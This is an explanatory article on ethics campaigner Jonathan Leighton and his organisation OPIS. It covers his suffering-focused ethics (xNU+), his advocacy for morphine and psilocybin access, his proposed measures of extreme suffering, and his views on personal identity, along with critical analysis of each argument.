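# Jonathan Leighton's interviews and talks on preventing intense suffering

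## From a first book to talks on pain relief, 2011–2020

Jonathan Leighton is an ethics writer and campaigner, based in Switzerland, who argues that preventing intense suffering in humans and other animals should come before every other moral aim. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Jonathan Leighton*, he grew up in Montreal, earned a degree in biochemical sciences at Harvard in 1988 and a doctorate in biochemistry at the University of Basel in 1995, then left the laboratory to work in the Swiss fragrance industry and later at communications agencies in Geneva. He had first hoped to improve wellbeing through biomedical research but turned to the larger question of how to make society gentler, according to OLBIOS's *Correspondent Switzerland*. He published his first book, *The Battle for Compassion*, in 2011, and in 2016 he founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering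 (OPIS), a small group that combines research with campaigning. He has made his case in books, a short film, conference talks and podcast interviews.

### Suffering-focused ethics

Leighton's position belongs to suffering-focused ethics, a family of ethical views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. The usual contrast is with classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarianism keeps only the second half of that sum: the aim is to minimise suffering, and added happiness earns no separate credit. Take a choice between two outcomes for eleven people:

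- Outcome A: ten people enjoy 10 units of happiness each, and one person endures 60 units of suffering.
- Outcome B: all eleven feel neither happiness nor suffering.

A classical utilitarian chooses A because it scores 100 − 60 = 40 and B scores 0. A negative utilitarian compares only the suffering, which is 60 units in A and none in B, and chooses B.

Magnus Vinding, who cofounded the Center for Reducing Suffering, takes one of the positions in between. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding starts from classical utilitarianism but puts the interest that people in extreme suffering have in avoiding it before anything else. Extreme suffering here means suffering that the sufferer finds unbearable and that may make them prefer not to exist. Leighton places it at about 9 out of 10 and above. Intense suffering, the phrase in OPIS's name, is a broader category that includes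 extreme suffering.

### *The Battle for Compassion* as a book

A post titled *‘The Battle for Compassion’* announced the 2011 book on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The post summed up the book's position as "negative utilitarianism plus", a negative utilitarianism that still values existence. One reader replied by asking whether this meant "a constant utility minus however much pain you feel", and added that a view with any positive values is not negative utilitarianism.

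Whether the objection is only about a name depends on the choice at hand. Suppose the reader's guess is right, and every living being adds a fixed amount *c* to the value of the world while suffering subtracts from it. With *N* beings and total suffering *S*, the value is *cN* − *S*. If the same beings exist whatever one does, as in a decision about pain relief, *cN* is the same for every option. The view then ranks outcomes exactly as negative utilitarianism does, so the objection is only about the name.

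The objection has substance when a choice changes how many beings exist. A familiar complaint against negative utilitarianism is that it would welcome a painless end to all life, because a world without life has no suffering. A positive *c* blocks that conclusion so long as the average life contains less suffering than *c* is worth. But the same constant permits a trade that suffering-focused thinkers mostly want to forbid. With *c* at 5, thirteen extra lives free of suffering (65 units) outweigh one person's 60 units of agony. If existence counted only as a tie-breaker, it would never outweigh suffering, but the view would again favor the painless end of life. The constant is the commenter's reconstruction, and Leighton may have valued existence in some way that does not add up like this. Still, the "plus" has to change some conclusions, and it does so in precisely the cases where the view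 stops being negative utilitarian. Leighton kept the plus sign in xNU+, the framework of his 2023 book.

The book was also an early sign of his interest in AI. Chapter 13, "Where We're Headed", discusses the Singularity, a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. It mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, several times, which may have been most of the book's appeal to the forum. The person who announced it there wrote that the book was for a popular audience and did not reflect their own views. One commenter asked whether it had any value beyond mentioning things the readers already cared about.

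### The film and the founding of OPIS

In March 2015 Leighton released *The Battle for Compassion*, a 20-minute film with the same title as the book and subtitles in French, Spanish and Arabic. According to the film's description, he demands that reducing intense human and animal suffering become the highest ethical priority, and he calls for compassionate and rational decision-making structures that meet the needs of all.

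The first demand got most of the attention. GBS Schweiz, a Swiss think tank on whose advisory council Leighton then sat, left out the second when it summarised the film in *The battle for compassion* (2015). According to its summary, the film's message is that civilisation should clarify its core values and converge on preventing horrible suffering in any sentient being, meaning any being that can have experiences, including suffering. But the second demand shows that Leighton was already thinking about how societies make decisions a year before OPIS existed, and well before its work on government.

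OPIS adopted both demands. It promotes the principle that nothing matters more than preventing or relieving the suffering of sentient beings, with the highest priority for those who suffer most intensely, and its stated vision includes decision-making that is "rational, evidence-based and suffering-focused". OPIS has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, under the username jonleighton, Leighton calls compassionate ethics in government the "larger goal" and describes morphine and psychedelics as the focus of the work so far.

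Leighton's October 2018 post, *Relieving extreme physical pain in humans*, is the most careful statement of OPIS's ethics from these years. He accepts that happiness is valuable to those who feel it, but denies that creating more of it is urgent or ethically important. He thinks saving lives matters because of the suffering that a death causes or prevents. This position is some way from valuing existence for itself, and closer to plain negative utilitarianism than the 2011 label suggests. He also argues that unbearable pain may differ in kind from the pain of stubbing a toe, and that even if they differ only in degree, the worst pain could deserve orders of magnitude more weight.

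### Morphine at the UN, March 2018

OPIS first applied these ideas to morphine. On 14 March 2018, OPIS and International Doctors for Healthier Drug Policies (IDHDP), a London-based network of physicians, held a panel in Geneva during the 37th session of the UN Human Rights Council. The invited experts came from the World Health Organization, Médecins du Monde, Swansea University and the Pain & Policy Studies Group.

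A video of the event accompanies TRANSCEND Media Service's *Ending the Agony* (2018). IDHDP's *Morphine as a human right* (2018) attributes to Leighton the remark that nothing can justify withholding an effective treatment from people in severe pain. The same remark appears in Spanish in that day's press release, OPIS's *La morfina como derecho humano* (2018), so it was a prepared statement. Leighton's guide for the panel, *Ending the agony* (2018), contains the full written case.

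Millions of people with terminal or life-threatening illnesses, most of them in low- and middle-income countries, cannot get morphine, which is cheap and easy to make. In his October post, Leighton took his numbers from a 2017 commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*. It estimated that at least 61.1 million people had severe health-related suffering in 2015, and perhaps 20 to 30 million patients a year need morphine. He calculated that people in poorer countries spend at least 250 million days a year in moderate to severe pain, or about 685,000 person-years. That figure overstates the extreme cases because it includes moderate pain, but it also leaves out chronic pain and anything else beyond the commission's twenty diseases.

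The gap has little to do with cost. A 30-day course at 100 milligrams a day cost about $36, and the commission estimated that meeting the worldwide shortfall for palliative care would cost $145 million at the lowest international prices. Leighton blames strict regulation, untrained doctors, poor distribution and a fear of addiction that affects all three.

His argument to governments did not require them to accept OPIS's ethics. The guide appeals to the Golden Rule and to the many traditional moral systems that put the worst off first. It also cites UN experts on health and on torture, who had both written that states must make essential pain medicines available. In *Why access to morphine is a human right*, Leighton writes that human rights do not exist independently of human institutions, and that the Universal Declaration never explicitly mentions a right to be free of preventable suffering.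 He describes the recognised right to pain medicine as "an additional legal and persuasive tool" where ethical thinking has failed to move a government. He hopes that law will one day guarantee all sentient beings a right not to suffer.

He asked governments for four things:

- a central strategy, with a working group that brings together health officials, drug regulators, care providers and academics;
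- looser rules on doses, on days of supply, on storage and on who may prescribe;
- a large expansion of training and of oral morphine, on the model of Uganda, where nurses prescribe it and Hospice Africa Uganda makes the liquid centrally from powder;
- information campaigns to remove the stigma from opioid painkillers.

The guide answers the fear of addiction with figures that the Global Commission on Drug Policy took from a 2008 article. Among patients with no history of substance misuse who received opioid painkillers, 0.43% misused them and 0.05% became dependent. Leighton also quotes the International Narcotics Control Board, which described diversion to the street as "virtually non-existent" in its report for 2008. This evidence was a decade old by the time of the panel, the Global Commission itself described the research as limited, and the percentages exclude the patients most at risk.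 The evidence is strong enough to support giving opioids to people who are dying, for whom dependence hardly matters, but it is weaker support for long-term treatment of chronic pain.

Leighton makes a better argument in the same guide, where he asks policymakers to imagine the situation reversed. If cancer and AIDS patients everywhere already had enough morphine, any reasonable minister would deal with the associated problems rather than take the morphine away.

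One reader of the October post cited a Cochrane review of long-term opioid treatment for non-cancer pain, in which 22.9% of patients taking the drugs by mouth stopped because of adverse effects. Leighton replied that side effects matter less for terminal cancer patients, and that for a substantial fraction of chronic pain patients nothing else works well enough. When another reader raised West Africa's opioid crisis, Leighton answered that it involved codeine and tramadol, which are less strictly controlled than morphine.

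He had also estimated what advocacy would cost per person helped. A $50,000 campaign in a country such as Guatemala, with a 5% chance of opening access to morphine for half of 5,000 patients a year over ten years, would spare an expected 1,250 people pain at $40 each. By his rough figures, a malaria programme spared a child the disease for about $4, so the case for morphine depends on how much worse the pain is than malaria. It also depends on the 5% chance, which he assumed and called conservative. At 1%, the cost would be $200 per person.

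A third exchange concerned the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a measure that counts one year in full health as 1. Leighton complained that two months of relief from agony would count as only a fraction of a QALY. A commenter pointed out that the scale allows negative values, so relief could lift someone from −0.5 to +0.1, a gain of 0.6 a year. The commenter was right, but over two months that gain is 0.1 QALY, so Leighton's complaint more or less holds.

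The panel led Hospice Burkina, the palliative care association of Burkina Faso, to ask OPIS for help. OPIS supported the association's national conference in Ouagadougou in December 2019, where the organisers expected about 100 participants, according to IDHDP's *Burkina Faso takes major step forward on palliative care* (2019). Worldwide, progress has been very slow. In June 2026, the Institute of Tropical Medicine (2026) presented an estimate that, at the current pace, countries with low availability would need around 230 years to reach even half the level of rich ones.

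### Psilocybin for cluster headaches, June 2020

By 2020 OPIS had turned to a second group of patients whom drug law keeps from an effective treatment, people with cluster headaches. In June that year Leighton gave a talk on cluster headaches and psilocybin, the psychoactive substance in "magic mushrooms", at the EAGxVirtual Unconference, an online effective altruism event. He made the case for improving access in his proposal for the talk, *Improving access to effective medication to treat cluster (“suicide”) headaches*, and in a write-up that September, *OPIS initiative on access to psilocybin for cluster headaches*.

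A cluster headache centres on one eye, and people liken it to a red-hot ice pick driven into the brain. Patients rate the pain close to 10 out of 10. An attack typically lasts an hour and can recur several times a day. Most patients have bouts of one to three months, once or twice a year, but about 15% have the chronic form, which can go on for years with hardly a day's break. Leighton cites a suicide rate twenty times the population average. Existing treatments help many people, but each has limits. Oxygen, for instance, is safe and stops most attacks, but it is cumbersome and does not prevent the next one.

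*Legalising access to psilocybin to end the agony of cluster headaches* (Leighton, 2020), the policy paper that followed the talk in November, says that some 8 million people worldwide have the condition. OPIS's web page is more careful and gives 8 million as the number who will have it at some point in their lives, so fewer are ill in any one year. Either way, it is a small group by the standards of global health. Leighton argued in the proposal that the severity of the pain greatly increases the scale of the problem. This argument depends more on his ethics than the one for morphine did. Almost any moral view favours giving morphine to the dying, but putting a condition that affects one person in a thousand near the top of the list requires a view that gives extreme pain very heavy weight.

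He wanted governments to decriminalise psilocybin, either for these patients alone or as part of a broader reform, and to explicitly allow its use in treatment. OPIS was preparing a white paper for the Finnish government with a local patient association, and planned a self-treatment guide for patients. Leighton noted that even some patient organisations avoided the subject. He guessed they feared that promoting illegal drugs would hurt their credibility.

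The evidence he could offer in 2020 came mostly from patients' reports and surveys. OPIS's *Cluster headaches* describes one study in which more than 70% of those who had tried psilocybin or LSD reported at least moderate protection from attacks, and prevention was complete in 40% of cases. Such figures are probably too high, because people who seek out an illegal drug and then answer questions about it are not a random sample, and a survey has no placebo group.

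Clinical trials have since suggested that psilocybin works, but on average provides much less than the complete relief some patients describe. In a trial published in 2022, attacks fell by about 30% in the three weeks after the first of three doses, but there were too few participants for the result to be statistically significant. In a blinded extension, a second round of doses six months later cut attack frequency by half, which was statistically significant. The trials were small and used low doses, and some patients responded much more than others.

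The campaign's one clear legal success outside Switzerland came on 7 June 2024, when Health Canada granted a cluster headache patient legal access to psilocybin after OPIS worked with the Canadian non-profit TheraPsil. Swiss doctors could already prescribe such substances under compassionate-use rules. In November 2026 OPIS sent four recommendations to an expert panel of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, including that patients be able to take these drugs at home and that inadequately relieved suffering be central to deciding who may have them.

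## The case for the urgency of suffering, 2023

Leighton set out the ethical theory behind these campaigns in his second book, *The Tango of Ethics*, published in January 2023, and presented it to three audiences that year. On 24 January he was the guest on *It's All About Food*, Caryn Hartglass's show on the Progressive Radio Network. In September he gave a talk called "Unexpected value" at EAGxAustralia, an effective altruism conference in Melbourne. The talk came out as a 29-minute podcast episode in June 2024. While in Melbourne, he also recorded a two-part interview with Adam Ford on 23 September for the channel Science, Technology & the Future.

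No transcript of the three appearances seems to be available. The radio show's page, Responsible Eating and Living's *Jonathan Leighton, The Tango of Ethics* (2023), has only a biography of the guest. The Lifeboat Foundation lists the topics of the Ford interview as OPIS, the primacy of suffering, ethical frameworks and compassionate governance. The talk has the fullest description. According to the summary of *Unexpected value* (Leighton, 2024), he would discuss how many rationalists and effective altruists think about happiness and suffering, then argue for a framework that puts the urgency of extreme suffering first but leaves room for human intuitions. The steps of the argument can be found in his writings and in a 2024 conversation on the Sentientism podcast, whose host published notes with quotations, though he may have presented it differently in 2023.

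### Urgency and the lifeless planet

Leighton starts from how suffering feels to the sufferer. Someone in agony wants it to stop, and that wish is part of the experience. In Sentientism's *If you combine rationality and compassion you have the essence*, he calls suffering "a state of being that inherently calls for action". This is what he means by urgency, and it doesn't depend on an observer or a moral rule. He tries to avoid words like "ought" and "should".

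He says the absence of happiness has no such urgency. He gives the example of a barren, rocky planet in a distant solar system. Nothing about the planet creates a need to fill it with life. People may want to do so, and he doesn't say they can't, but the urge comes from them. If one animal there were in agony, something would urgently need to change, even if nobody on Earth ever learned of it.

He also appeals to tranquilism, a theory from Lukas Gloor, a researcher in suffering-focused ethics. Tranquilism holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if they have no craving for it to change. A classical utilitarian ranks being lost in a wonderful concert above looking calmly out of a window, because the concert contains more pleasure. A tranquilist finds nothing wrong with either moment, so neither needs improving. Leighton says emptiness needs no change either.

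The planet is an easy case, because nobody there misses anything. Someone who lives a flat, joyless life is a harder case. Leighton can reply that if they long for more, the longing is suffering, and if they don't, nothing is wrong. This reply is consistent, but it counts every felt lack of happiness as suffering, so no example could show that a lack of happiness is urgent in its own right.

A critic can also accept everything so far and still reject the conclusion, because the happiness in a new life might be good even if nobody needs it, and enough of it might be worth some suffering. To rule this out, Leighton needs a further premise, that only what is urgent has ethical weight. He gives it in OPIS's excerpt from *The Tango of Ethics*, where he holds that a thing matters ethically if it has an "inherent urgency" to change, and argues that only suffering has that. Most of the disagreement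 is over this premise, which is close to a definition and which a classical utilitarian has little reason to accept.

### Why he rejects offsetting

If only suffering is urgent, happiness for some people cannot cancel extreme suffering for others. Suppose a project would create new happy people but require torturing one person. Using invented numbers, the torture counts as −10,000 units of wellbeing, and each new person adds 5. On this view, no number of new people would cancel the torture.

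| New happy people | Total | Classical utilitarian | Leighton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 − 10,000 = −5,000 | rejects | rejects |
| 2,000 | 10,000 − 10,000 = 0 | indifferent | rejects |
| 3,000 | 15,000 − 10,000 = +5,000 | accepts | rejects |

Giving the torture more weight doesn't remove the problem. If it counts a hundred times as much, the classical utilitarian still accepts it, but in exchange for more than 200,000 happy people instead of more than 2,000. The extra weight that Leighton suggested for the worst pain in 2018 would therefore still let enough happy people justify the torture, whereas in 2023 he denies that any number could.

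Leighton told the Sentientism podcast that people are tempted to offset suffering with happiness because they want to put everything on the same numerical scale. He thinks wanting a happy and meaningful life is a different kind of thing from needing relief, so the two can't be measured on a single scale.

### xNU+

Leighton calls his framework xNU+, a name OPIS explains letter by letter. The U stands for utilitarian, but only in the narrow sense of doing as much good as possible, without adding suffering and happiness together. The N stands for negative, the traditional label for a focus on suffering. The x limits the priority to extreme or intense suffering, which excludes pinpricks and the occasional headache. The plus sign stands for the recognition that people need and want happy, meaningful lives, and that a workable ethics has to accommodate this and some of their moral intuitions.

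Contrary to a reader's guess about the 2011 announcement, the plus sign doesn't add a constant to a sum. Leighton's main argument for it is practical. In the book excerpt, he writes that people feel frustration and injustice when their intuitions are thwarted, and that these feelings are forms of suffering and can lead to conflict and much worse suffering. Anyone who wants to reduce intense suffering permanently must therefore respect those intuitions. The book's title refers to this back-and-forth between detached reasoning and ordinary human wants.

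This again raises the question of what the plus sign in xNU+ stands for. If it stands only for what reduces suffering in the long run, then xNU+ is negative utilitarianism with good practical advice. If the wish to live and thrive counts independently, the theory has a second principle and needs a way to settle conflicts between the two. Leighton seems to want the independent version, because he says the two belong at different ethical levels. But in his announcement, *New book* (Leighton, 2023), he also calls xNU+ "a form of negative utilitarianism". His firmest commitment in the excerpt is that "existence does not justify extreme suffering".

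The framework gives no formula for choosing between one person in agony and a thousand people in severe pain. Other things being equal, OPIS prioritises the most intense suffering and the situations that affect the most individuals, but these priorities can conflict. OPIS accepts that even in theory some choices depend on intuition or arbitrary decisions.

### Measuring the worst suffering

A government that wanted to follow this theory would need to measure extreme suffering, and Leighton thinks the usual health metrics do this badly. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as jonleighton, he objected to treating a 0–10 scale as if every step were the same size. He thinks that bringing someone from a true 10 down to 8 is "probably far more significant" than from 3 to 1, even if the extreme suffering lasts a much shorter time. He also thinks that pain that makes people try to kill themselves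 has a quality that such a scale doesn't capture, and that even a logarithmic scale probably wouldn't.

The wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) illustrates the problem. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year. A rise from 1 to 3 and a rise from 7 to 9 both count as two WELLBYs per year. A patient with cluster headaches may be fairly satisfied with life between attacks, so the score can fail to reflect the attacks at all.

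Leighton has several complaints about the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which adds years lost to early death to years lived in poor health. Each condition has a weight between 0 and 1, but average weights level off at about 0.6 or 0.7 even for some of the most disabling conditions. The weights come from asking healthy people to compare illnesses they don't have. If a patient commits suicide to escape pain, a DALY count that includes the suicide may reflect the lost years more than the pain.

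His most dramatic argument is against the QALY, which he had already criticised in 2018. In the excerpt he argues that if planners used it to compare whole populations, several people with a terrible chronic illness could count for more than one healthy person. If the illness scores 0.3, four patients total 1.2 QALYs a year, compared with 1 for the healthy person. Leighton admits that this may be more a theoretical criticism than one of how people use the measure. The argument also depends on the illness having a positive score. The scale allows negative scores, and at −0.2 each the four patients would total −0.8.

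In 2017 the *Lancet* commission whose morphine figures Leighton used had proposed a suffering-adjusted life year, modelled on the DALY. Leighton would drop the years lost to early death, because someone who has died no longer suffers, and keep only years lived with suffering. He would then add two measures alongside it:

- Years Lived with Severe Suffering (YLSS), for suffering at about 7/10 and above;
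- Days Lived with Extreme Suffering (DLES), for suffering at about 9/10 and above.

A patient who has three hours of attacks a day, rated 10/10, for 90 days of the year suffers for 270 hours, or 11.25 DLES. The same hours are only 0.03 YLSS, which is why Leighton counts extreme suffering in days. If a treatment reduces every attack to 8/10, the DLES figure falls to zero and the YLSS figure stays the same. Reducing an attack from 3/10 to 1/10 changes neither figure.

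Because the measures use thresholds, a fall from 9.1 to 8.9 reduces a patient's DLES to zero, while a fall from 10 to 9 doesn't change it. The measures also add suffering across people, so 1,440 people who each spend one minute at 9/10 have the same total as one person who spends a day there. Leighton's separate bands stop moderate suffering from obscuring the worst, which was his main worry, but the aggregation problem remains within each band. He wants the measures to make the worst suffering visible, not to move large resources away from patients who suffer moderately. He would also like to use them for other animals.

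Estimates of extreme suffering depend heavily on how researchers collect the data. *How much should we value averting a Day Lived in Extreme Suffering* uses an estimate of about 3 million such days a year worldwide from cluster headaches. An online pilot survey that OPIS ran in 2024 and 2025 implied around 500 million. The lower estimate came from modelling the pain of individual attacks, while OPIS asked patients to recall a whole year of suffering, including psychological suffering. Leighton thinks patients probably overstated how long it lasted, perhaps several times over. The measure is sensible, but researchers can't yet use it to rank conditions very precisely.

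### Chosen pain, and lives rated 5 out of 10

People often accept pain for later gains. They run marathons, have operations and give birth, and many say afterwards that it was worth it. If happiness can make up for pain within one life, it isn't obvious why it could never do so across several. Leighton told Sentientism that choosing pain for oneself and imposing it on somebody else are "fundamentally different phenomena". A marathon runner's consent to pain doesn't justify making another person suffer, without their agreement, so that strangers can be happy.

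The answer works well against the sum with the tortured person, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Parents put small children through painful treatment without their consent, and almost everyone approves. Leighton could say that the treatment prevents worse suffering or that the pain isn't extreme, but then something other than consent would decide the case. He also believes that separate personal identity is an illusion, which makes it harder to rely so heavily on the difference between oneself and others.

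He has a stronger reply for extreme pain. Someone who agrees to agony in advance can only imagine it, and may withdraw their consent once it starts. He doubts that many people who had experienced cluster headaches would choose them, whatever else their lives contained. If he is right, people's willingness to suffer is poor evidence that happiness can compensate for the worst suffering.

A second objection comes from OPIS's own survey. Its 485 respondents rated their lives at 4.8 out of 10 on average. The 42 who still had cluster headaches and had named them first among their sources of suffering averaged 5.5. One commenter asked Leighton whether such a patient would change places with someone in a poor country who rated their life 2 out of 10 but had no cluster headaches. If the patient would, the rating must be missing something, and if not, it is unclear why money should go to the patient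 first.

Leighton replied that rating one's life is a momentary judgment, which is different from experiencing an attack. People who have learned to look on the bright side may cope better between attacks, but the attacks are still unbearable. Many of these patients also came from support groups, and people are unlikely to fill in a survey during a severe attack. Only one of the 485 reported physical pain of 10/10 when surveyed, and that person didn't have cluster headaches.

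The reply is convincing about the attacks, and it supports measuring them separately. But the commenter also worried about overruling people's accounts of their own lives. Leighton trusts patients when they rate their suffering and gives much less weight to their rating of life as a whole. This difference hardly matters for pain relief, because patients want the attack to stop however they rate their lives. It matters more when he argues that a middling score can't justify creating new people who will suffer unbearably. Some patients might say their own lives were worth starting.

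### How far the standard criticisms reach

Standard negative utilitarianism, as the EA Forum's entry *Negative utilitarianism* describes it, makes no exception for trivial pains. It therefore ranks an empty world above a world full of bliss in which one person pricks a finger. xNU+ avoids this because the x excludes trivial pains such as pinpricks.

Toby Ord, a philosopher and early effective altruist, wrote the best-known critique of negative utilitarianism, "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian", in 2013. According to Socrethics, he was surprised that some of his friends in effective altruism held a view that mainstream philosophy had discarded. Of the versions Ord distinguished, xNU+ is closest to what he called lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, which holds that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. Like Leighton, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius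 thought that goods cannot counterbalance some sufferings, as Vinding notes in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of "Why I'm not a negative utilitarian"* (2022).

Any threshold creates a problem for cases near it. If suffering at 9/10 has absolute priority over suffering at 8.9, then sparing one person an hour at 9 comes before sparing a million people a year at 8.9. Leighton can make the threshold less precise, and his "approximately" suggests that he would. But then he can't decide cases near the threshold or say exactly when happiness can no longer compensate for suffering.

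According to the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017), the most common argument against negative utilitarianism is that it would oblige anyone able to end all life to do so. Leighton denies that his view creates any obligation to take destructive steps, and he avoids the language of duty. This does not fully answer the argument, because his theory could still rank a painless end to all life above every alternative. He also cannot appeal to the suffering people feel when their intuitions are violated, since nobody would be left to feel it. Only the independent version of the plus sign, which counts people's wish to go on living for its own sake, avoids this conclusion.

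Classical utilitarians have a similar problem, since their theory would favour killing everyone if happier beings could replace them. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Vinding quotes the philosopher Johan Gustafsson as accepting that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts for classical utilitarianism, and so do little to decide between the two. Gustafsson offered new counterexamples that he thought affected only the negative view, but Vinding answered that the classical view faces similar and worse ones. The comparison helps Leighton answer classical utilitarians, but is much less help against someone who rejects both theories.

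The forum post *Against Negative Utilitarianism* challenges the foundation of his view. It argues that it would be very surprising if bad experiences had a special status that put them beyond any comparison with good ones. Leighton holds that they do, and explains this by their urgency. Brian Tomasik, who writes essays on reducing suffering, made a more modest case in a December 2021 reply to the post. He thinks the two sides start from conflicting intuitions. He finds it more obvious that creating a thousand blissful people is wrong if it requires one person's torture than that pleasure can outweigh a pinprick, though in his own life he tends to act as if it can.

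## The Sentientism conversation, 2024

The fullest record of Leighton explaining his ethics aloud is an 83-minute conversation with Jamie Woodhouse, who runs the Sentientism podcast and promotes "evidence, reason and compassion for all sentient beings". Sentientism released it on 2 February 2024, a year after *The Tango of Ethics* came out. Woodhouse's published notes quote Leighton in short fragments and omit most of the reasoning that connects them. Some of that reasoning appears in Leighton's writing and on OPIS's ethics page.

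Woodhouse begins by asking his guests what is real. Leighton, whose father was a physicist, sees the world as physical. He grew up in a Jewish household that he called more traditional than religious, and Sentientism's short profile *Jonathan Leighton* describes him as non-religious. He still values spirituality, by which he means an intense feeling of meaning and nothing supernatural. His example was sitting in a circle with other people, lighting a fire and reciting poetry. He said nobody can be fully absorbed in that while also analysing it scientifically.

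### Ethics without "ought"

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or wants. Leighton told Woodhouse that he avoids this framing altogether and builds his ethics from things people can truthfully say about experience. He argued that without experience, there would be no one for anything to matter to. Even if there are no moral facts, agony still matters to the patient who feels it, so giving up moral realism doesn't commit Leighton to saying that nothing matters.

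Leighton objects to moral words partly because they are ambiguous. Someone who calls factory farming wrong may mean that it feels wrong, that people should stop it, that it is irrational, or that it breaks the rules of a particular moral framework. He thinks philosophers tend to use such words in a loftier sense, which he calls "morality with a big 'M'". OPIS considers the labels "right" and "wrong" a distraction and puts little emphasis on judging how virtuous people are.

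Leighton is more confident about judging states than actions, where he thinks "we're on shakier ground". Anyone can see without a theory that a cluster headache attack is a bad state. It is much less clear whether a charity is right to spend its money on access to psilocybin instead of morphine. That depends on how many people each campaign would help, how the pains compare and what else the money could do. Even someone who knew all this would still need a standard for judging actions to call the charity's choice wrong.

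Leighton holds that rationality and compassion together are the essence of moral thinking. For people who are already compassionate, these are enough to guide action without an "ought". Compassion, as he defines it, includes the motivation to relieve suffering, and rationality helps them find the means. For example, a nurse might have one dose of morphine and two patients, one in pain at 9 out of 10 and the other at 4. If she wants to relieve pain and can see where the dose will do the most good, she can decide to treat the first patient without appealing to a moral fact.

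Leighton suggested to Woodhouse that compassion is rational, so that one could start from rationality alone and arrive at compassion. But for this argument to bind someone who doesn't care, "rational" needs the authority he denied to "ought". In *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, Howard and Laskowski (2023) compare the reasons not to move a pawn three spaces with the reasons not to drive drunk. The rule about pawns binds only people who are playing chess, whereas some philosophers think the reasons against drunk driving have a more genuine authority. If rationality is like the rule about pawns, a callous person can opt out of it, but if it binds people whether or not they care, Leighton has reintroduced an "ought" under another name.

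He can therefore use his ethics to advise people who care about suffering, but he can't use it to show that indifferent people are mistaken unless the argument for compassion from rationality succeeds. This limit may matter little to a campaigner, since a minister who feels nothing for patients without morphine probably wouldn't be moved by a proof that moral facts exist.

### Three views of the self

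Leighton's argument that compassion is rational depends on what a person is. He told Woodhouse that a self that is stable over time and separate from others is an illusion, though people exist and their experiences are real. He distinguished three views, which the philosopher Daniel Kolak had set out in his 2004 book *I Am You*:

- **Closed individualism:** each person is a distinct individual who persists through life. This is the ordinary view.
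- **Open individualism:** there is only one subject of experience, and it lives every life.
- **Empty individualism:** there is no lasting subject, and a person is a series of separate moments of consciousness.

Suppose that Anna and a stranger will each have a cluster headache attack tomorrow. On the closed view, only one of the attacks will be Anna's. On the open view, both will be hers. On the empty view, neither will happen to the Anna who exists now, because each attack belongs to a later moment of consciousness. Leighton described the open and empty views as two ways of looking at the same issue, and both do imply that neither attack is more Anna's than the other.

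In the Future of Life Institute's *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2020), the consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez Emilsson gives an argument for the empty view. If past, present and future all exist equally, he argues, then a waking day is a huge number of snapshots of experience, each a separate individual. He is more careful about mystical experiences, a common source of belief in the open view. People who feel during one that they have merged with the cosmos often conclude that everyone is one consciousness, but he suggests that only their sense of self may have changed.

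Doubts about the closed view don't prove the open one either. The philosopher Garrett Thomson objected to Kolak that subjects of experience may not be countable. If so, saying there is one subject is as mistaken as saying there are billions.

### From no separate self to concern for everyone

Leighton said that a correct understanding of identity "automatically leads to a concern for all suffering". According to Philosophy Talk's *Derek Parfit and Your Future Self* (2023), a central question in Parfit's philosophy was whether people should treat their future selves any differently from other future people. Leighton's argument answers no, and seems to go like this:

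1. Anna has a reason to prevent her own agony tomorrow.
2. No lasting, separate self ties her to that agony and cuts her off from the stranger's.
3. So she has just as much reason to prevent the stranger's agony.

The third step also requires the premise that only a lasting, separate self could justify giving one's own suffering extra weight. *Eigenism* (2026) rejects this premise. It treats identity as a matter of degree and holds that concern should increase with how closely people are connected, so Anna can favour her children and friends without being indifferent to everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her connection to herself tomorrow is 0.9 and her connection to the stranger is 0.01. The stranger's agony, at 60 units, then counts as 0.6 for her, while a mild headache of her own, at 2 units, counts as 1.8. She would therefore still treat her own headache first, even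 without a sharp boundary between herself and others.

To avoid this result, Leighton has to say that memories, character and affection make no difference to how much suffering matters. This is plausible for the pain itself, since the stranger's weak connection to Anna doesn't make the agony milder. It is harder to accept that they make no difference to what Anna has reason to do. Most people think a parent may save their own child before a stranger's, and it is hard to explain why if all suffering counts equally.

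The argument could also fail at its first step. According to Qualia Computing's *Candy Flipping Optimized*, personal identity is the great motivator for avoiding suffering, hence the saying "no self = no problem". If Anna dreaded tomorrow's attack only because she expected to be there, losing her belief in a lasting self might leave her indifferent to both attacks. Leighton can avoid this result because he finds the urgency within suffering itself, so for him suffering matters because of what it is like, whoever has it. But anyone who accepts this premise already has a reason to care about the stranger, so the argument about identity only removes an excuse for caring less.

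A more direct argument, which Cato Unbound's *Human Vulnerability and the Fiction of Individualism* (2018) attributes to the Buddha, is that giving up the individual self makes people more compassionate because another person's suffering is also their own. If Anna will suffer both attacks, self-interest gives her a reason to prevent both. But this argument requires the open view to be true, and proving that takes much more than proving the ordinary view false.

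### People as containers

Woodhouse was worried that such views might depersonalise people. Some forms of utilitarianism treat beings as mere containers of utility, so that only the total matters, not who suffers. He asked whether the Buddhist idea that personal identity is illusory carries a similar risk.

The reply in the notes is to distinguish chosen from imposed suffering, as Leighton also does when arguing against offsetting. This distinction rules out imposing pain on one person for the benefit of others, but it relies on the boundaries between people that he calls illusory. On the open view, a person tortured for the sake of a happy crowd is the same subject as the crowd, so the torture looks like a marathon that one runner finds worthwhile. Kolak drew utilitarian conclusions from open individualism. On the empty view, even the marathon runner imposes pain on later momentary selves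 who never agreed to it.

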